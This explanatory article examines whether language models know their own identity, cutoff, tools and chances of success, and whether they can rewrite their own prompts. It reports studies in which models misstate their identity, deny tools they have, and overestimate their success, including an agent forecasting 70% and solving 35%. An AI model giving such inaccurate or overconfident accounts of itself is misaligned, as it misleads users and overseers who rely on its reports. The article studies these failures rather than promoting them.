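# Whether language models can accurately rewrite their own prompts and report their own capabilities

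## What counts as a model knowing itself or rewriting its own prompt?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers first adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of writing. They then train it on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so any information the model needs but didn't get from training has to reach it while it runs, mostly as text.

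The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Part of it comes from the user and part from a developer, whose standing instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's first message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, starts every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text gives Claude current information about the company's models and products, but updates to it do not apply when outside developers use Claude through the programming interface. The same model may therefore answer a question about itself correctly in one setting and wrongly in another.

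A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model opens when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes a design in which the system prompt initially contains only the skill's name and a short description (about 100 tokens), and the model loads the instructions when a request matches the description. An agent is a model that directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, where the model follows a path that a programmer set in code.

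Users routinely ask language models what they can do, and developers ask them to write prompts, including prompts for themselves. Suppose a user attaches a spreadsheet of regional sales and asks whether the model can open it and will handle it correctly. The model can give a true answer for very different reasons, and the reason determines how far to trust its next answer.

### Where a true answer can come from

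One source of a model's statements about itself is its training text. The model may have learned that assistants like it can read Excel files, and it may repeat this whether or not it is true in the app where it is running. Most training text was written before the model existed, so it describes earlier systems or people. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. In the last of the description's six steps, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan interpret the description as an imitation of how human writers talk about their work, which seems hard to dispute.

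A model can also learn about itself from its current prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that includes the English text of a system prompt, names the model, lists a spreadsheet agent (Claude in Excel) among the company's products, and recounts a suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026, adding that Claude knows of these events only from the notice. It also tells Claude to check for itself whether a file the user mentions is there, since the user may have forgotten to attach it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that the prompt for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, went further by instructing Claude to search for a suitable tool before concluding that it lacks one. When a user asks "can you open this spreadsheet?", then, the best method may be to look for the file and a suitable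 tool and try to open it.

The model's own earlier output belongs with this second source. Once the model has written a sentence, that sentence becomes part of its input, and the model can draw conclusions from it as any other reader could.

That leaves the model's internal state, the numbers (activations) that the network computes as it processes this particular text. Suppose they reflect that the workbook's layout is unfamiliar, and this leads the model to answer "I may get the totals wrong". No document supplied that answer, but the model need not have inspected anything to produce it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier work on how a model distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. That mechanism appeared to be separate from those that retrieve facts about the name. A sound "I don't know" can come from a dedicated circuit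 like this, without the model examining what it knows.

### Introspection and privileged access

Philosophers use "introspection" to mean a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes a case that few would count as introspection, in which someone learns that they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror. The belief is true and concerns the person's own mind, but anyone else in the room could have learned of the anger in the same way.

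For a language model, introspection means making a true report about itself that is caused by the internal state it describes, not by training text or visible cues. Truth alone is a weak test of introspection because a model can learn true statements about itself from training. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) is usually right, but Lindsey points out that it may say so only because developers trained it to. It would presumably say the same thing if engineers could change its architecture and keep the training text.

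Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The influence must be internal, which excludes a model inferring its state from its own replies. The fourth condition, which is harder to define, is that the model must represent internally that it is in the state before describing it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the part of the network that favours the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about" because the question invites it, then adds "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is accurate and its cause is internal, but the model did not need to recognise its own state to produce it. To address this, Lindsey uses concept injection, which adds the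 activity pattern of a known concept to the model's activations and then asks the model whether it notices an unusual thought. A correct "yes" requires a step beyond producing the stimulated word, though Lindsey concedes that this gives only indirect evidence on the fourth condition.

Privileged access is a different idea, although writers often conflate the two. It compares what the model and an outsider can know about the model. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know without watching yourself but other people have to infer from your face or words. In the paper's strict version for language models, a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can recover the fact because its internal states encode it, while an observer who has only its input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

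Researchers disagree about how much the outsider comparison matters. Comșa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition on which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal chain links it to the internal state. Their example was sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model cannot read the setting directly, but it can see the text that the setting shaped, so a correct guess qualifies. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a doctor takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer, and the patient correctly reports a fever. The lightweight definition would count this as introspection. Song and colleagues' stricter definition requires the process behind a self-report to be more reliable than any process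 a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They also ran the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always judged their temperature high when told to write a "crazy" sentence and low when told to write a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, models judging their own setting did no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same request and sentence. The thermometer objection looks decisive for practical purposes, because there is little reason to ask a model about its own temperature if other models can judge it just as well from the text.

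*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by comparing two models. A model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The paper's example is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data included many corrections of the model's arithmetic, another model could reach the same conclusion by reading the corrections, so the statement is probably not introspective. Without such corrections, it could be.

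Some cases are hard to classify under any of these definitions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, though nobody had trained it to describe itself. The model learned this from training, but not from any sentence it could repeat. This report would probably fail Binder and colleagues' test, since a second model that studied the examples could draw the same conclusion. Lindsey nevertheless thinks that such a report requires the model to access its own internals.

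A model can also have privileged access without introspecting in Lindsey's sense. If a model is asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number, it might run part of the computation that would produce the answer and base its reply on the result. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation. It could let the model predict its own answers better than outsiders can without recognising any internal state, and Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling.

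A correct self-description may contain nothing specific to the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The answers about agents in general predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself.

### Four abilities under one name

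At least four abilities pass for self-knowledge, or get credit from it. The spreadsheet question touches all of them.

| Ability | A statement of this kind | What decides whether it is right or useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting product facts | "This app lets me read Excel files." | The developer's documentation and the tools actually present |
| Forecasting success | "I will probably get the totals right." | Results over many comparable tasks |
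| Reporting behaviour or internal states | "I tend to skip hidden sheets," or "I am unsure about column F." | Records of the model's conduct, or experiments that alter its internal state |
| Writing prompts | "List any hidden sheets before adding anything up." | Task scores with and without the instruction |

A model can get every product fact right and still fail at everything else in the table. Any competent model can repeat a notice it has read about Claude Opus 5. Developers make use of this ability. Tessl's *product-self-knowledge* lists a skill that directs Claude to look up Anthropic's product details because its memory of them may be outdated or wrong. Getting these details right doesn't show whether the sales totals will be correct.

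Forecasts depend heavily on knowing how hard a task is. An accountant who has never used Claude could warn that merged cells and hidden sheets cause trouble. In Blandfort and Pawar's capability evaluation, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to the model, because models largely do badly on the same subjects. A model could therefore forecast its results there well while knowing almost nothing specific to itself.

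Even perfect introspection would not guarantee a good forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can know by introspection alone that they will feel depressed if their candidate loses an election in November. Similarly, a model that reported its present uncertainty exactly could still fail to foresee that the third sheet in a file is corrupt. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) starts from the fact that a language model cannot execute itself before it answers, so it has to estimate what it would do. An agent with tools can test itself by opening the file and making a trial run, but its report is then no longer a forecast.

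It also matters whether a model is asked to assess itself before or after it answers. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks a model whether it has the knowledge to answer a question, and separately asks it to answer and give a confidence score. The benchmark separates the two because a finished answer gives the model evidence it can use to judge itself, such as a muddled calculation.

Prompt writing differs most from the rest. A model might know that it skips hidden sheets but not know which instruction would prevent this. Another might write the right instruction simply because such advice is common in spreadsheet manuals. False beliefs about itself can also lead a model to write a harmful prompt. If it wrongly recalls being unable to read Excel files, it may write an instruction to convert every file first, and any model following that prompt will waste effort or lose data.

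### Three things people call rewriting a prompt

"Rewriting its own prompt" sometimes means only that a model rewords a request once, before it starts the task. For example, the user types "sort out this sheet", and the model turns it into "open the workbook, total sales by region, and flag any blank cells". The model has no evidence yet of how the task will go, so any improvement has to come from a general sense of what makes a request clear.

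Revising a prompt after failures is different because the model has evidence from traces of past attempts. Each trace records the question, the output and, where known, the score. If the totals were wrong every time the workbook had a hidden sheet, the model can add a line about hidden sheets to the prompt. The information it needs is in the traces, where a human or another model could also find it.

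A model can also write standing instructions for later use. After finishing the sales job, an agent might leave notes, or a whole skill, for next month's workbook. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, improves its outputs using its own notes. Writing such instructions is harder than fixing a prompt for a task in plain view, because the model has to guess which details will still apply, and the session that reads the notes may have no other record of the job. A skill also needs a clear description. In Anthropic's design, Claude matches each request against the skill's short description, so it may never open excellent instructions if the description is vague.

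"Its own" is also ambiguous. In many studies, the model that writes the prompt (the writer model) is different from the model that works under it (the task model). Often a large model writes for a smaller, cheaper one. A prompt that a model wrote for itself may also be used later with its successor. When a large model's prompt helps a small one, the gain is evidence of skill at writing prompts, not of self-knowledge. When a model's prompt helps the same model, self-knowledge is one possible explanation, but the traces or ordinary good advice could explain the gain equally well. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the task model and the traces the same and change only the writer model.

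## Where does a model get facts about itself as a product?

Training data is an unreliable source of product facts, although reciting them looks like the easiest of the four abilities because somebody has usually written the right answer down. Most training text predates the model, while the developer settles the name, price, usage limits and features near release or changes them afterwards. A new model that answers a question about its price from memory is therefore likely to give a predecessor's price. The developer can add late training examples about the new model, but these go out of date as soon as the price changes.

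Training text can also give a model the wrong identity. Many developers train a model partly on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, argue that the student model picks up the teacher's way of describing itself along with its skills. They did not trace how any of the models they tested had learned its answers, so distillation remains a hypothesis. They asked 16 models indirect questions about identity and followed up when a model was evasive. Depending on the model, the rate of conversations with a direct claim to a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The questions were designed to elicit errors, so ordinary users would see far fewer. The rate fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of the Chinese model Qwen, and from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi, another Chinese model. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer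 versions more heavily on their own identity.

### How often models misstate their identity and cutoff

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, sent "What model are you?" to 25 models through the API, collected ten answers from each, and sorted the 250 answers by hand.

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 12.8% |
| Only the right developer or model family | 43.6% |
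| A different model from the same developer | 10.4% |
| A model from another developer | 25.2% |

Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3 named themselves exactly, and they did so every time. Claude Sonnet 5 answered "GPT-5" all ten times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash named another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, all ten times, so repeating the question would not have exposed either mistake. Four Qwen models replied only "Qwen" in 39 of 40 cases, which is vague but true, and arguably as much as they had grounds to say.

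In an earlier study, however, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) named their correct family in 314 of 320 trials, though never their exact model. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four, got its family right every time, so its successor did worse in Yan and colleagues' test. The two studies used different procedures, which may account for part of the gap, but newer models don't necessarily identify themselves more accurately than older ones.

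Models also misstate their knowledge cutoff, the date their training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could have known the answers before they were reported. An algorithm looks for dates at which a model's accuracy drops sharply. The paper compares the cutoff measured this way with the developer's published date and the date the model gives when asked.

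Of the 23 models with a published cutoff date, six gave that date and 17 gave an earlier one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before its official cutoff of July 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to be very cautious about its knowledge, or that it is bad at judging what it was trained on. Another possibility is that it was repeating training text about GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model whose published cutoff is September 2021. That would fit with the wrong dates all being too early, since training text can only describe models that already existed.

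Published cutoff dates are often a better guide, though a model's knowledge can end before or after them. *FinCutBench* (2026) measured when models' financial knowledge ends, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the result matched the published month. Two OpenAI models knew things from two and four months after their published dates. But for gpt-oss-120b, Pęzik and colleagues found that reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, ten months before the official date. A published cutoff describes the training data, and a model may retain little from the last months of that data.

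Even a model with the right cutoff date can be wrong about what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US economic facts such as inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The models chose among possible values and, in a separate question, reported whether they knew the value or were guessing. GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, when its accuracy also ended, but before then it often claimed not to know facts it could answer correctly. Overall, it answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% of the facts it claimed not to know right, against about 27% for random guessing. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, overestimated its knowledge and kept claiming to know facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped to chance.

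Qian and colleagues then told GPT-5 to answer as if the current date were before each event. The share of cases in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed at about 75%. The prompt's wording seems to have changed what the model reported about its knowledge, but not the knowledge itself.

### Facts in the system prompt

The simplest remedy is to write the facts into the system prompt, as Anthropic does in its own apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page, reproduces the English prompt of 1 September, which states the model's name, its place in the Claude range and its cutoff (the end of June 2026). The prompt also lists the other current models and products such as Claude Code, a programming agent. It covers users switching models halfway through a conversation, so that Claude does not dismiss an earlier message from a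 model with a different name or cutoff.

The list closes with "Claude's product knowledge ends here". When users ask about message limits, costs or how to do something in the app, Anthropic wants Claude to say it doesn't know and point them to the support site. Claude should refer questions about the API to the developer documentation. The prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 set the same limit.

When Claude says it doesn't know a price, the reply is sensible, but it doesn't show that Claude learned no price in training. Claude may well have learned one. Anthropic scripts the reply in advance, apparently because it has decided that an outdated price is worse than none.

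Prompts also go out of date. The September prompt describes Fable 5.1 as the newest model in its family, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now presents a newer one. Anthropic can correct this by editing the prompt, which is far easier than retraining the model, but it also has to keep the prompt consistent. According to the September prompt, Claude has no access to documentation, yet a paragraph earlier the prompt allows it to search the documentation for Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for the messaging service Slack.

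Some of Claude's statements about itself and its sister models come only from its prompt. The clearest example is a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about the suspension of two models. According to the notice, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic asks Claude to confirm these events if a user brings them up, and to look for newer information if it can search.

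A model can easily treat an event as false if it has no record of it. Willison notes that the Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current US president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which had a later knowledge cutoff. Without the notice about the suspension, Opus 5 might likewise have confidently denied it to a user who asked.

Sometimes a model's answer about itself rests on text that outsiders cannot see. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that lets it end a conversation. The previous model's published prompt had mentioned this tool and the new one did not, but Fable 5.1 still gave detailed rules for using it. It would end a chat if the user asked and confirmed, or as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect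 the conversation and a clear warning. According to Fable 5.1, further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on, and the published text does not include them.

Willison accepted this account, and it is plausible. The rules differ from those in the last published prompt, which called for a single warning, so the model was not just repeating that prompt. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the answer against the hidden text. The model could have got a detail wrong or filled a gap from its training, and the answer would look much the same.

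Willison could not look up the rules, but Fable 5.1 could recite them, apparently because the hidden block was in its context. Any other competent model given the same block could recite them equally well, so this does not appear to be privileged access.

### When a model denies having a tool

A model can also be wrong about what it can currently do. One likely cause is that its training text contains many examples of assistants that could not browse the web or open a file, and a newer model may imitate them. Another is tool search. In Claude's apps, the descriptions of some tools stay out of the prompt until the model searches for them, so even a model that read its prompt perfectly would deny having some tools that are available to it.

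The Opus 4.7 instruction to search first, which Willison reported, in effect replaces the model's self-report with a check. Willison has compared system prompts to warning signs, since a sign forbidding something suggests that somebody once did it. On that reading, earlier Claude models denied having tools often enough for Anthropic to notice. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happened or how much the instruction helped.

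Anthropic does not publish the tool descriptions either, so Willison asked Opus 4.7 for them. It named 23 tools, including web search, a weather lookup and a recipe display. The list is useful, but the model also got this information by reading its context, so the list could omit any tool whose description had not yet been loaded.

### The product-self-knowledge skill

The product-self-knowledge skill gives Claude instructions for looking up facts such as prices and limits. A prompt that listed them all would be long and soon out of date.

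Suppose a developer asks Claude Code which version of Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) it requires. According to *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), the software lists the names and descriptions of all installed skills in the definition of a single tool, called Skill. The description of the product-self-knowledge skill mentions Node.js requirements, so Claude should call the tool. The tool returns the location of the skill's folder and the text of its instruction file. That text becomes part of the conversation, and Claude works out the answer from it without a separate program.

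The instruction file is about 2 kilobytes and contains almost no product facts. In the copy at *Claude-code-sdk product-self-knowledge*, Claude first identifies whether the question concerns the API (the Claude interface for programmers), Claude Code, or the Claude.ai app. It then goes to the official source for that product. For the API and Claude Code, it finds the specific page through a documentation map, an index of pages, and for Claude.ai it uses the help centre. After checking the details, it answers with a link and the name of the product. If it is still uncertain, it refers the user to the documentation.

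So the Node.js answer comes from the current installation page, and nobody has to edit the skill when Anthropic changes a price or a requirement. The URLs in the file can still become outdated, and two circulating copies already give different ones for the Claude Code map. If Claude can't open web pages, the file gives it little more than links to pass on.

None of these copies comes directly from Anthropic. Tessl and Playbooks' *product-self-knowledge skill* are entries in third-party directories, which index files from the code repositories of unrelated users. The wording is nearly identical across those repositories, which suggests a common original, and the subject makes Anthropic the most likely source. But Anthropic does not appear to have published the skill. Its examples of the skills that come with Claude Code include one for the Claude API but not product-self-knowledge. The skill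 is also missing from Claude's list of the contents of its public skills folder, in a transcript that Willison (2025) quotes in *simonw/claude-skills*. These absences prove little, because the first list is incomplete and the second dates from October 2025. The copies show how somebody designed the skill, but not which version, if any, Claude uses today.

The skill's description exists in two versions. The earlier one, which Playbooks reproduces, calls the skill an "authoritative reference" and recommends it when users ask about capabilities, installation, pricing or limits. The later version tells Claude to "stop and consult" the skill whenever its own response would include specific facts about Anthropic's products. It also explains that Claude's training data may be outdated or wrong.

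The trigger now depends on the model's answer rather than the user's question. Suppose a user asks for a program that uses Claude to summarise emails. This isn't a question about Anthropic's products, so under the earlier description Claude might write the code from memory and name a model that Anthropic has since retired. The later description explicitly covers such programming tasks, as well as comparisons between AI companies and marketing copy that mentions Claude's prices.

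More importantly, the later wording applies whether or not Claude feels unsure. The file's first principle tells the model to check the documentation "when uncertain", which works only if the model is unsure about the facts it would get wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 ten times out of ten, and nothing in the record suggests it had doubts that could have led it to check. A rule that covers all facts about Anthropic's products avoids this problem, because the model only has to recognise that it is about to state one.

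A broad trigger fires too often. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Problems with product skills* warns that broad descriptions load instructions that don't help with the task, and that a company's skills may overlap so much that the agent has no clear basis for choosing between them. The article recommends stating what a skill does not cover. The later description of product-self-knowledge has no such exclusions, and its section on the API could plausibly overlap with Claude Code's own API skill.

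Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the skill makes Claude's answers more accurate. Tessl reviewed the skill's text against a set of quality criteria and gave the description 100% and the instructions 72%. The reviewer praised the clear triggers and the brevity, but found no worked example and no guidance on what to do if the documentation is unreachable or two pages conflict. These comments are reasonable, but Tessl ran no tasks with the skill, so its scores don't measure Claude's accuracy.

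A proper test of the product-self-knowledge skill would be fairly easy to run. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that compares outputs with and without a skill, using judges that are not told which is which. The questions should include some that Claude answers correctly without the skill, some where its training data is out of date, and some where the product fact is a small part of a programming task. It would also be worth recording how often Claude opened the skill file.

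### Claude Code's guide to itself

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that Claude had too little information about Claude Code, the program it was running in. It could not tell users what a slash command (a shortcut typed after a "/") did, or how to add an MCP server, which connects the program to outside tools and data.

The team considered putting all of this into the system prompt, but users rarely asked such questions, and the extra text would have been there while Claude wrote code, its main job. Anthropic worried about "context rot", a model's tendency to perform worse as its prompt fills with material it doesn't need.

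So the team gave Claude a link to its documentation, to load and search when a question came up. This worked, but Claude pulled large chunks of documentation into the conversation to find one-sentence answers, and the text stayed there after the user went back to programming. The product-self-knowledge skill seems to have the same weakness, because it also has Claude read documentation pages during a conversation.

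The team then added a subagent called the Claude Code Guide. A subagent is a second instance of a model, with its own prompt, that the main agent calls for a particular job. When a user asks about Claude Code, the main agent passes the question to the Guide, which follows detailed instructions about how to search the documentation and what to extract. The Guide returns only the answer, so the pages it read never enter the main conversation.

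Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "can still get confused" when users ask how to set it up. The article gives no error rates for any of the three stages, so it is hard to judge how much the Guide improved accuracy. Anthropic's stated reasons for building the Guide mostly concern the clutter of the link method, which had already produced answers.

### Accuracy by lookup

All of these designs can make a model's statements about itself true without requiring the model to examine itself. A different company's model could open the product-self-knowledge file, follow the same route, and report Claude's requirements and prices just as well. The phrase "your training data may be outdated" would apply to that model too, as it does to every language model. The result is therefore not introspective by Song and colleagues' standard. The skill is useful because it gets the right answer without relying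 on the ability that failed in Yan and colleagues' test.

The skill can fail in the same ways as any reference work. If Claude does not open it, Claude answers from memory, and the user may see no difference except a missing link. If the documentation is wrong, Claude will repeat the mistake and cite an official page for it, which could make the answer more convincing than a bad guess. A correctly reported figure can also mislead. A model that looked up the published cutoff of gpt-oss-120b would correctly report July 2024, but a user who relied on that date when asking about events from early that year would probably be disappointed.

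Documentation also describes the product only in general, so it cannot forecast how Claude will do on a particular workbook.

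## Can a model tell in advance whether it will succeed at a task?

A user with a difficult workbook can estimate whether a model will get the totals right by checking how often it succeeded on similar workbooks, or by asking it. Few users have records of the model's past results, so most would have to ask.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured how well a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know". This suits a question such as "What is the capital of France?", but fixing a bug takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. So in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to P(IS), the probability that an agent built on a given model will succeed at a whole task.

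### Overconfidence and discrimination

A set of forecasts can be too high on average, and it can also fail to separate the tasks a model will pass from those it will fail. These are different faults. Suppose a model makes forecasts for N tasks. Let pᵢ be the probability of success it gives for task i, and let yᵢ be the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

overconfidence = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (y₁ + … + y_N)/N

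which is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank the tasks. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple meaning. Pick at random one task that the model passed and one that it failed. Then

AUROC = P(p_pass > p_fail) + ½ P(p_pass = p_fail)

A score of 1 means that every success had a higher forecast than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

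Suppose a model totals ten workbooks and gets four right. Beforehand, it forecast a 70% chance of success on each of those four and 20% on each of the other six. Its average forecast was 40%, the same as its success rate, so its overconfidence is zero, and its AUROC is 1. If every forecast were 30 points higher, at 100% for the four and 50% for the six, its overconfidence would be 30 points, but its AUROC would still be 1 because the order wouldn't change. A second model with the same results that forecasts 40% for every workbook also has zero overconfidence, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its forecasts are useless for deciding which workbooks to hand over.

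Overconfident forecasts are easier to correct than uninformative ones. If a model's forecasts are always 30 points too high, a user who knows this can subtract 30, but no adjustment can add information the forecasts lack.

A recent OpenAI model greatly overestimated how many open mathematical conjectures it could settle. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for almost three weeks, using web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle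 about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled nine, with proofs checked by computer.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's average forecast was 61.7% and its success rate was 10.3%, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems it rated highest.

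I̶t is worth being careful with both numbers.

Asking for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success may have pushed the forecasts up, since nearly half of them were just above that minimum. The ranking result is based on only nine successes, which were not independent because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

### Forecasts before any work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on whether models can forecast their own success. The first tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and Claude on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model do the task. The instructions warned that failing later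 would be "a very costly mistake", which should have encouraged caution.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Among the Claude models, however, those with higher average scores on four benchmarks were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

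Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning for this experiment because the model could otherwise have solved such a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their success on longer jobs, in which an agent types commands into a terminal to do tasks such as configuring a system or repairing code. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone, before taking any action. In the table, the implied forecast is the actual success rate plus the overconfidence.

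| Benchmark | Model | Actual success | Overconfidence | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 points | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 points | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 points | 63% |

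On the easier benchmark, TBLite, the models' success rates differed by 31 points but their forecasts by only about nine. Qwen3.5-9B forecast almost as high a success rate as GLM-5.2 but was far worse at the tasks, which is the main reason it was far more overconfident. The results would look much the same if each model were estimating how a typical capable agent would do. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, so their forecasts did respond to difficulty, but their success rates fell further.

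The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, misjudged its chances on one task but evidently had some idea of its limits on another. The first task involved a web connection with token authentication. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the second task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

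### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a job pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the job is worth taking when p is above 50%. A model that forecasts a 75% chance of success on every job would take them all, with a predicted profit of 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 per job. If it actually succeeds at 35% of them, it averages 0.35 − 0.65 = −$0.30 per job. Over 100 jobs, it loses $30 instead of making the predicted $50, whereas declining every job would have lost nothing.

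The break-even probability of success rises with the cost of failure. If success pays G and failure costs L, a job is worth taking only when the probability of success exceeds L/(G + L). With a $1 reward and a $3 penalty, the break-even probability is 75%.

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, on 100 difficult software tasks. Before starting, the model predicted a success rate of about 70%, but it solved 35% of the tasks.

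Some discrimination would limit the losses. Suppose the model forecasts 85% for half of the 100 jobs and 65% for the rest, while the true success rates are 60% and 10%. The averages are still 75% and 35%. The model takes every job, since both forecasts are above 50%, and loses $30. An employer who knew the model's record could tell it to take only the jobs it rates at 85%. It would then make an average of 20 cents on each of 50 jobs, or $10 in all.

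In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from such losses. They offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. For each contract, the model gave a forecast and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the code and found out whether the code had passed. The whole history stayed in its prompt, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

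The experiment had 512 such sequences, and on average the model could do half of the tasks. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its successes and failures perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted contracts less often as failures accumulated, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal rate. Profits rose substantially for the Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

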